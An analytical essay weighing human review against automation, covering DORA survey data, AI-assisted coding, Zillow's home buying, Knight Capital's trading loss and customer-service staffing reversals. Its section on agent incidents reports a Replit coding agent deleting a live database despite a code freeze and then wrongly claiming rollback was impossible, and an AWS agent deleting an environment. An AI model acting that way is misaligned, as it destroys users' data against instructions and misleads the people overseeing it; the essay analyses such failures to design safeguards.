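Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim's book *Accelerate* (2018) draws on four years of surveys with about 23,000 responses. Teams that needed outside approval had longer lead times, released less often and recovered more slowly, while their change failure rate was no better or worse. The book therefore calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

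The survey provides little support for full automation, although that conclusion sounds like an argument for it. Forsgren and her colleagues found better delivery performance among teams that used peer review or had no approval process, but they reported the two groups together, so the result doesn't show which group did better.

DORA's 2019 survey had almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group.

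DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. The survey data supported this, but part of the pattern is arithmetic. Suppose each of 20 changes has a 2% chance of causing a failure. If the team releases them one at a time, its change failure rate is 2%. If it releases all 20 together, the release has a 33% chance of failing, even though the code contains no more faults. Large batches do make failures harder to diagnose, because the team has to work out which of the 20 changes caused the problem.

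Boards may also be poor at catching errors. DORA notes that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. In the earlier formula, such a board has a high *c*, because of the delay, and a low *k*. DORA recommends peer review for individual changes, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for changes the team flags as high-risk. The board can then spend its time on coordination between teams and on larger decisions, such as whether to accept more risk by releasing early.

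### Whether approval gates cause poor performance

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it looks because DORA sorts teams using all four measures, and a gate that delays releases directly worsens two of them, lead time and deployment frequency. A team could therefore be classed as a low performer because its gate is slow, even if the gate has no effect on failures.

Low performers were also only 12% of the sample, or roughly 120 people. If half of all respondents worked under a formal gate, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 17% of that half were low performers, compared with 7% of the other half.

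Cause and effect may also run the other way, since DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after problems with their releases. Suppose a troubled firm creates a change board, and the board cuts its failure rate from 30% to the average of 15%. A survey taken afterwards would find the same failure rate at firms with and without boards, so the board would appear to have had no effect. Each respondent's data come from a single point in time, so they can't rule this out.

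DORA found respondents through its own contacts, social media and referrals, and says the sample is probably limited to organisations familiar with the practices it studies. The respondents also rated their own teams, and such ratings can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment cited in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), AI tools slowed programmers by 19%, but the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

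A firm with many teams could test this more reliably by replacing the approval board with peer review for a random half of the teams, then comparing the cost of outages between the two groups. There is good evidence that outside approval delays changes, but without such a trial, the claim that it has no safety benefit is only plausible.

### More code and a longer queue for review

In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% said they used AI at work. People who relied on AI more reported higher throughput, a combined measure of deployment frequency, lead time and recovery time. They also reported higher instability, which combines the change failure rate with the share of releases that are unplanned repairs after an incident.

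A year earlier, DORA had estimated that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. AI adoption has since become associated with higher throughput, but it is still associated with higher instability. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that this is no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to speed up and stability comes second.

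DORA tested whether instability matters less when AI also helps teams repair faults quickly, and found no sign that it does. Instability was associated with worse products and more burnout regardless of how much people used AI.

The 2025 results compare different people, and DORA no longer describes them as effects. They also don't separate AI-written changes that a colleague reviewed from those nobody reviewed. In mid-2025, respondents mostly used AI through chat and predictive text, so the survey is a poor guide to agents that now write and submit whole changes.

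The most likely source of trouble is that AI has sped up writing code more than checking it. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the extra checking a "verification tax" and warns that testing and approval have to grow with the volume of code. Its sample calculation, which uses planning assumptions rather than measurements, has the change failure rate rising from 5% to 6% after a firm adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime (InfoQ, 2026).

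A small increase in the number of code changes can cause a large delay. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 100 changes in a 40-hour week. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a change spends waiting and under review is one week divided by the spare capacity. That is two hours with 80 changes a week and eight hours with 95, so 19% more changes make the process take four times as long. At 100 or more, the queue keeps growing until reviewers start skimming or some changes skip review.

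Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found signs of both. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, and its latest data cover 22,000 developers. Its summary, *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, gives these changes:

- median time in review rose by 441%
- the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31%
- the average change grew by 51%
- bugs per developer rose by 54%
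- production incidents per merged change rose by 243%

The developers also completed 66% more large pieces of work each, so firms gained output along with the extra incidents. Larger changes explain only part of the rise in incidents. If risk grows in proportion to size, a change that is 51% larger should cause 51% more incidents, but incidents per line of code would still have more than doubled.

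Faros benefits from alarming figures, and its data can't show that AI caused the incidents. A longer review time doesn't mean a more careful review either. In the study by Yu and colleagues, waits also grew as reviewers gained experience with AI agents, but the reviewers commented less.

Faster coding also doesn't always lead to faster releases. CircleCI, whose software runs tests and deployments, analysed 28 million automated workflows. The average number of workflows rose by 59% in a year, but nearly all the growth came from the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. DORA describes a similar split at Adidas. Teams that got fast feedback and could release independently reported productivity gains of 20–30%, while teams that depended on the company's central business software gained little or nothing.

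A firm can respond by adding automated checks instead of reviewers. At Spotify, the number of changes merged each month more than doubled with AI, and the company strengthened its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). This approach is sensible for faults that a test can detect and a rollback can undo, but riskier as a complete replacement for peer review, because maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

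### When an agent deletes the live system

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. By Lemkin's public account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The deleted data included records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data.

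Lemkin thought he had an approval gate, but he had only given the agent an instruction that the software did not enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. It also planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Separating the databases makes this kind of loss much less likely without taking a reviewer's time.

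Amazon had a similar incident in December 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour outage after its coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. According to The Stack, one employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

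Amazon blames the outage on user error, because an engineer's access settings were too broad. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The two accounts are compatible, since an unsupervised agent can do more damage when it has too much access. Although Amazon considers the outage minor and doesn't blame it on AI, it later introduced mandatory human peer review for access to production.

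### Amazon's return to stricter review

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). An internal document reportedly listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but Amazon deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

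The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is right, a person was already checking the AI's output and failed to catch the error, so the incident is poor evidence against full automation.

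NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset". Engineers had to document each change to 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, and get two reviews before deploying it. This is consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule applied whether or not the engineer had used AI. The reset is the clearest reported case of a large firm tightening human review after outages linked to AI tools, though that link is disputed.

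The possible losses were large enough to justify many reviews. On 2 March, Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders, according to a Business Insider report quoted in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*. An internal review found that the company's AI tool Q was a primary contributor. Suppose each lost order cost Amazon $5 in profit, and a second review takes $50 of an engineer's time. The incident would then have cost about $600,000, as much as 12,000 reviews. Ignoring the cost of delay, the extra review would be worthwhile if it prevented at least one such incident in every 12,000 changes.

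DORA's warning that extra approvals worsen stability applies only partly here, because it concerns approval by boards and senior managers outside the team. Two reviews by engineers who know the system could be much quicker and catch more problems. Limiting the two-review rule to 335 critical systems also avoids delaying changes that can do little harm.

Outages would probably have become less frequent after such a bad week even without the reset, so a drop wouldn't prove that the reviews worked. Amazon could test whether they do by requiring the second review for only a random half of the changes to those systems.

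## Losses from automated pricing, home buying and trading

A firm that buys a house or a share at too high a price can't undo the purchase the way a software team can usually roll back a bad release. It can only hold the asset or sell it at a loss. The US property company Zillow wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars on homes in 2021. The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after about 45 minutes of faulty trading. Sellers on Amazon's marketplace have had smaller accidents.

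Like other reported losses, these cases don't show how often automation fails, but they can help identify which safeguard was missing. Human review may not have been that safeguard, because people at Zillow were already checking prices and nobody at Knight could have checked the orders fast enough.

### How Zillow priced homes

Zillow's property website publishes an automated estimate of a home's value, the Zestimate. In 2018 Zillow launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, made small repairs and resold them. The chief executive, Rich Barton, wanted it to buy 5,000 homes a month.

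Investors later sued Zillow over the business, and their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) describes how Zillow set prices. Zillow typically started from the Zestimate, which pricing analysts then adjusted. Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. If the owner liked the initial offer, Zillow inspected the home and deducted the cost of repairs from its final offer.

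Zillow employed more than 100 analysts to compare its algorithm's price estimates with sales of similar homes, according to *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, Wall Street Journal, 2021). The checks reduced the risk of overpaying but made it harder to trade many homes quickly and cheaply. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's value, as the opening offer on some homes. It still evaluated each home in person before making a final offer (CNN, 2021).

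Zillow planned to profit from fees and related services, so it aimed for a return within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes themselves. In the first quarter of 2021 it made about 5.5% on them before interest, partly because house prices were rising faster than its models predicted. Its offers were too low to attract enough sellers, and it was falling behind its purchase target and its main rival, Opendoor.

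### A price increase that analysts couldn't change

That spring, Zillow started Project Ketchup. It programmed its pricing system to increase offers automatically after analysts had confirmed a price. One of these add-ons could raise an offer by as much as 7%.

One former analyst quoted in the complaint says he could change other values in the pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on. He once priced a home at $800,000 and saw the system add $75,000. By his account, add-ons applied to about 10% of offers at first, roughly half by the summer and 90% by September. Another former employee believed the add-ons raised offers by an average of 7% to 8% nationwide.

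These are allegations from unnamed witnesses. Zillow denies wrongdoing, according to PYMNTS, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027. But neither side seems to dispute that the add-ons existed. A 2025 appeal ruling in Zillow Group's *Cert Petition Appendix* (2026) records the company's argument that it revealed its "manual overlays" only after the period covered by the lawsuit.

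It is less clear who or what determined the size of the add-ons. A judge's summary of the allegations describes purchasing managers raising the algorithm's price, but the former analyst believed the add-ons reflected the machine-learning team's view of where prices would be in 60 to 90 days. Either way, the analysts made their checks before the last automatic step and had no authority over the resulting price.

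Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021, twice as many as in the first, and made almost 6% on those it sold. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). By autumn, Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, expected to sell homes at a loss of 5% to 7%.

The good second-quarter result was a poor guide to the offers Zillow was making at the time, because many of the homes sold that quarter must have been bought before the largest add-ons. Current listings were a better warning sign. In October, KeyBanc Capital Markets examined hundreds of Zillow's homes for sale and found two-thirds listed for less than Zillow had paid. The average shortfall on those homes was 4.5%.

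On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it had bought in the third quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

### Why Zillow overpaid

Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Buying thousands of homes offers little protection against misjudging the whole market. If Zillow misjudged each home's price by 10% at random, the errors would almost cancel out over 9,680 homes, to an average of about 0.1%. But if it overestimated the market's growth by five percentage points, it would overpay by about 5% on average, however many homes it bought. The market cooled that summer. In the price range where Zillow seems to have bought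 most, annual growth in the number of homes sold fell from 48% in May to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021).

Zillow's push to buy more homes could also explain a loss of this size. If an analyst valued a home at $400,000 and the system added 7%, Zillow would pay $428,000. If the home then sold for $400,000, Zillow would lose 6.5% of what it paid, which is within the range Barton expected.

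This match doesn't prove that the add-ons caused the loss, because the analysts' prices may have been wrong too. The former analyst says he reviewed homes that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days and always concluded that they would have sold at his price. But he reviewed only those homes, and Zillow had judged him partly on how accurate his valuations were. Zillow could test his claim by comparing the analysts' prices, before any add-on, with what every home eventually sold for.

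The two explanations also overlap, since paying 7% more makes sense if prices are about to rise by 7%. One former employee says Zillow had concluded that its models were underestimating price growth. He also says that when he asked about overpaying, his supervisor told him the company had become more willing to take risks. Investors have an interest in blaming the managers, who have an interest in blaming an unpredictable market.

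Zillow's behaviour later in the year supports the investors' explanation. Project Ketchup seems to have ended informally around August, when the company was on course to meet its purchase target, but the former employee didn't think Zillow had removed the add-ons. By September, competitors had started to reduce their purchases and prices, according to Parker and Putzier. Forecast error probably started the losses, but the pursuit of volume better explains why they grew so large.

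Adverse selection may have added to Zillow's losses. Owners know things about their homes that a buyer doesn't, and those offered more than their home is worth are the most likely to accept. For example, Zillow might offer $400,000 each for homes that look identical in its data, when half are worth $380,000 and half $420,000. Its estimate would be right on average, but if only the owners of the cheaper homes accepted, it would lose $20,000 on every home it bought.

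Zillow's published evidence of accuracy could not have revealed adverse selection because it left out the homes Zillow bought, which are the ones adverse selection would affect. In February 2021, the company's chief analytics officer said that when owners turned down an offer and sold elsewhere, the price differed from the offer by less than 1%.

Raising offers can weaken adverse selection but increase losses. With a 7% add-on, Zillow would offer $428,000 for each of the 100 homes, and every owner would accept. Zillow would get the good homes as well as the bad ones, but its average loss per home would rise to $28,000 and its total loss would rise from $1 million to $2.8 million.

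Zillow may have suffered from adverse selection in southern California. Inman (2021) reports that an employee there said Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50% to 60%. But Barton said that only 10% of people who asked for an offer and eventually sold their home sold it to Zillow. The two figures presumably cover different places or different stages of the process. Adverse selection would also have affected the quarters when Zillow made money, so it can't explain the sudden swing to a loss unless it became much worse.

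Limited renovation capacity added to Zillow's losses. The complaint alleges that Zillow cut contractors' rates by about 20% and reduced the size of many jobs, so contractors turned down work and unfinished homes accumulated. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and materials. Business Insider, as quoted in the complaint, put the cost of holding a home at about $225 a day, so a two-month delay would cost roughly $13,500. The delays also left Zillow with more homes to sell in winter, when the market is usually weaker. But Zillow attributed the $304 million write-down to the prices it had paid for homes, so delays are unlikely to be the main cause.

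Zillow needed a hard limit on purchases, such as a cap on unsold homes in each city or a rule that stopped buying once new listings were priced below cost. Hiring more analysts would not have helped while the system could raise their prices afterwards. Zillow also needed better incentives, because it judged analysts on accuracy but gave them no control over the amount the system added, while the managers who could have removed that amount were trying to meet a purchase target.

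### Opendoor stayed in the business

Opendoor said it had designed its model to respond to changes in house prices, including seasonal ones. It reported record revenue in the third quarter of 2021, but also a net loss. Its ability to continue suggests that automated home buying was difficult but possible that year.

Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and home sales slowed, and lost less in 2023 and 2024. Zillow avoided that downturn by leaving the home-buying business. Opendoor's survival is therefore poor evidence that buying homes by algorithm is profitable. Comparing the two companies is also weak evidence about the value of human review, because they differed in many other ways.

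### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The original mistake at Knight was in a software update, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router sent each customer's order to the market as a series of smaller orders until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and controlled when Power Peg stopped, but didn't retest the function afterward.

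In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the update to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

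On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending child orders because it no longer received the count of completed trades. The router generated more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

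Knight had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, but nobody acted on the emails in time. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, send an alert or stop any orders, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. While the router was still running, the technology team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

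### Approving each order or limiting the total

A person could not have approved the child orders one by one. Knight made almost 1,500 trades a second on average, and a reviewer who spent one second on each would have needed more than 1,100 hours. A person could easily have reviewed the 212 parent orders, but these were genuine customer orders and even a careful reviewer would have approved them. The error was in the number of child orders, which a reviewer could not have detected by looking at any single order.

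An automatic limit would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in the first second. A limit that low might also interrupt normal trading, but at the same rate, a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. If losses were proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

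A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could also have caught the fault. A stop switch would have limited the damage, but only if someone recognised the problem and had the authority to use it. The faulty trading lost an average of about $10 million per minute, so five minutes of discussion before stopping it would have added about $50 million to the loss.

Human review would have been useful earlier, when Knight installed the software. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. If that check took an engineer an hour, it would have cost almost nothing compared with the loss. A firm can therefore let a system make millions of decisions without review and still require a second person to approve changes to the system.

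Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't look broadly at whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After the 2012 accident, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

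Hard limits also reduce the amount a firm should be willing to pay for a human reviewer, because they reduce the largest possible loss and so lower *L* in the earlier formula. Zalando's cap on weekly price changes has a similar effect.

### Repricing accidents on Amazon

Many marketplace sellers use software that adjusts their prices in response to competitors. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen described how two such programs, responding to each other, raised the price of an out-of-print textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, to more than $23 million. Used copies were on sale from about $35.

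One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of the other's. The second seller's program set its price at about 127% of the first's (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011). Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, so a price of $135 would pass $23 million after about 51 rounds.

The book's price peaked on 18 April 2011, when someone at the first seller noticed and cut that seller's price to $106.23. The other seller's program then set its price at $134.97, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. The sellers probably lost little more than the chance to sell a textbook at a normal price. A price cap would have prevented the spiral without anyone having to approve each change.

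Setting prices too low by mistake is more dangerous than setting them too high, because customers readily buy at the low price. On Friday 12 December 2014, a fault in a program called RepricerExpress cut the prices of many goods on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny. Fortune (2014) describes the fault as a self-reinforcing loop and reports losses of up to $30,000 for some sellers, while Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite losses of up to £100,000. A single fault in shared software can harm many firms at once, including firms that made no mistake in their own pricing rules.

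*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (Channel 4 News, 2014) reports that the fault lasted from 7pm to 8pm. A small business is unlikely to have someone watching its prices at that hour. A minimum price based on what the seller paid for the goods would have worked without anyone present, if it had run separately from the faulty software.

Amazon cancelled the "vast majority" of the one-penny orders, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). But one video-game retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. Holding back orders at unusually low prices would have given sellers time to cancel them, while letting normal orders go out without review.

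Spending limits can cap the losses from newer AI agents' mistakes in the same way. If Andon Labs enforced the budget it gave the agent at its Stockholm café, the agent's orders could not have cost the company more than that budget, even if they had been much worse than the rubber gloves.

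## Companies that reversed cuts to customer service staff

Cutting customer service staff is easier to undo than buying thousands of overpriced homes, because a firm can hire people again. Two of the best-known reversals are at Klarna, a Swedish pay-later company, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank. Both decided they needed more people than planned, but kept using AI. These cases are therefore mostly about how many workers a firm still needs alongside AI, and much less about whether someone should check what the AI tells customers.

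### Klarna's launch figures

Klarna launched its AI assistant in February 2024. OpenAI, whose models power the assistant, reports in *Klarna* that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers were as satisfied as with human staff, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

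Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the 700 worked for outside customer service suppliers, not for Klarna. Klarna had needed about 3,000 of the suppliers' workers and now needed a little over 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

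An assistant that took two-thirds of the chats thus replaced less than a quarter of the workers. Some of the remaining workers presumably answered phones or emails, but the assistant was probably also taking the quickest chats. If so, the launch figures overstate its performance, because they compare easy AI chats with a harder mix of human ones. When researchers at Alibaba compared chats that started similarly, customers rated the AI agent's chats lower than the human agents' chats.

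Nobody at Klarna approved the assistant's replies before customers read them, but customers could ask for a person. This is a form of exception-based review in which customers flag the cases that need a person. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's help documents accurately and soon passed him to a person.

### The admission of lower quality

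In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He said customers must always be able to reach a person. He had said much the same to CBS News a year earlier, so the promise was less of a change than it appeared from the headlines, but the plan to spend more on the people who answered was new.

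Klarna began a pilot in which customer service workers choose their own hours and work from home, an arrangement Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. The pilot had two workers when he described it. He hoped people hired this way would eventually replace the thousands of outsourced workers Klarna still used, according to the trade publication CX Dive. Klarna told Ivanova that, apart from hiring these freelancers, it was still not replacing employees who left. The AI assistant was handling two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month.

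### Klarna's costs and satisfaction scores

Klarna's reports to investors are more complete than the interviews. Fintech Takes quotes the annual figures from the prospectus Klarna filed before selling shares in the United States, and CX Dive reports the quarterly figures.

| Period | Customer service and operations cost | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023 | $240 million | −16% |
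| 2024 | $203 million | −15% |
| First quarter of 2025 | $51 million | −11% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $50 million | +19% |

Klarna's costs fell as fast in 2023, before it launched its AI assistant, as they did in 2024, so the figures don't support crediting the assistant with all the savings since 2022. AI may have contributed to the earlier fall too, because Klarna's workers already had an AI tool to help them. Klarna's most quoted figure, a 40% fall in customer service cost per transaction from $0.32 to $0.19, also doesn't isolate the assistant's effect, because the comparison starts in the first quarter of 2023, a year before the launch.

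Growth could explain all of the rise in Klarna's spending in late 2025, although the rise looks like a result of the reversal. Klarna had 32% more active users than a year earlier, so its cost per user fell by about 10%. Siemiatkowski said at the time that the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. The assistant could have saved money even as spending rose, if Klarna would otherwise have paid for an even larger human workforce.

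In the same month that Klarna's chief executive admitted that quality had fallen, the company told investors that customer satisfaction had not dropped since the assistant's launch. Both statements could be true, because an average can hide trouble with difficult cases. If one customer in ten has a complicated problem, and those customers' ratings fall by one point on a five-point scale, the overall average falls by only 0.1. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions.

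Leggett also wondered whether the original savings claims had more to do with Klarna's stock market listing in September 2025. Klarna had reasons to impress investors with its AI and to reassure customers that they could talk to a person, and its messages to each group roughly fit those aims. The cost figures are therefore better evidence than either message.

Klarna corrected only part of its customer service strategy. In February 2026 it still relied on the assistant, which it now compared to 800 full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expected the company's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year.

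### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank's reversal was faster and smaller. In late July 2025, the bank announced it no longer needed 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's workers, called this "an outright lie" and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Its members reported that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. Both sides could have been partly right, since staff would have been busier if the bot took 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more than before.

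The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week also seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls fill about 333 hours, or roughly nine full-time jobs. They would fill 45 jobs only if each call took about 50 minutes. However, the bot may also have shortened the calls that did reach staff, and the bank may have had other reasons for the cuts.

In August the bank kept the roles and apologised. It told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Staff could stay, move to another job at the bank or take redundancy. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and helped test the chatbot's responses, chose not to return.

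The bank reversed the cuts after about three weeks, according to Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. That was too soon to learn how service would have fared without the 45 workers, who made up less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff. The case is good evidence that the bank planned poorly and that the union could contradict its figures, but weak evidence about the bot, which the bank did not say it was withdrawing.

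The bank continued to cut jobs. In April 2026 it announced about 120 cuts, after an earlier round of about 300, as Henderson (2026) reports in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*. Of these, 43 were at its subsidiary Bankwest. The Bankwest cuts included mobile lending managers, and automation directly affected only six positions there. The new cuts are therefore weak evidence that the bank's AI had become good enough to replace its call-centre staff.

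### Firms that dropped the AI or kept the cuts

McDonald's went further than either company and ended its AI drive-through ordering system after three years. Ivanova lists mistakes such as adding bacon to ice cream and ordering 260 Chicken McNuggets for one customer. A drive-through leaves little time to pass a problem to an employee, because the customer and the cars behind are waiting. Klarna's assistant could pass a difficult customer to a specialist and still be useful for everyone else.

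Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) also lists IBM, which rehired some workers after its AI failed at tasks that required empathy or subjective judgement. IBM's cuts were largely in human resources. Ford, another frequently cited example, rehired engineers for quality control in car manufacturing.

Salesforce, a business software company, reports a much larger cut and has not called it a mistake. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that customer support staff had fallen from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations, according to CX Dive. *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*, a later CXM article about a Gartner survey, still cites Salesforce as a company that ties falling staff numbers to automation.

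Salesforce also sells AI agents to other businesses, so its account of its own success is partly advertising. The reduction of 4,000 support jobs shows that the company could operate with fewer support workers, but not how much profit it gained. Calculating that gain would also require knowing how much the agents cost and how many customers left because of worse support.

### How often firms rehire

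Surveys give a better idea of how common reversals are than a list of famous cases. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) gives the results of a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research company Gartner. Of these leaders, 21% said their organisation had reduced human staff because of AI. Seven percent had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months.

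The 7% is a share of everyone Gartner asked, the large majority of whom had made no AI-related cuts. If all the rehiring was at organisations that had made such cuts, about a third of those organisations (roughly 19 of 58) had already rehired. With a sample this small, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half. The share would be lower if some of the rehiring followed cuts unrelated to AI.

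The staffing firm Robert Half found that 29% of hiring managers in the United States and Canada who had cut a role mainly because of AI had rehired, according to Information Age. This is close to the third implied by Gartner's figures. The rate seems four times as high as Gartner's if it is read as a share of the companies surveyed, which is how TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) describes it.

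The surveys measure somewhat different things. Robert Half asked managers across many departments and found the most rehiring in finance (44%), human resources (35%) and technology (32%), with customer support lower. It counted any manager who had rehired for the same or a similar position, so a firm could cut 100 jobs, restore one and count as having rehired. Robert Half also earns money when firms hire, so its interpretation warrants some caution.

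Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. Forrester made a similar prediction about AI-related layoffs in late 2025. Headlines sometimes present these predictions as if half of firms had already reversed their decisions. Gartner's later survey is consistent with its forecast but doesn't yet confirm it, because firms that plan to rehire may not do so.

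Most firms had no cuts to reverse. In an October 2025 survey of 321 service leaders (Gartner, 2025), 20% had reduced staff because of AI, almost the same share as in the newer survey, and 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027, while 85% were giving human workers wider responsibilities.

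The cuts that did happen were usually moderate, averaging 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months, according to Gibson. A company that loses 20% of its staff each year, as Klarna does, could shrink that much in about ten months by leaving vacancies unfilled. It could then reverse the cut by advertising jobs again, and outsiders might not notice.

### What a reversal can prove

Rehiring is often a response to growth. If a firm's customers increase by 32%, as Klarna's did, and its AI keeps handling two-thirds of their questions, the third left to staff also grows by 32%. The firm then needs more people even if the AI is as good as before. A cut attributed to AI may also have had another cause. Gartner says the wider economy influenced most recent reductions, and a firm that cut jobs in a weak year may be hiring again in a better one.

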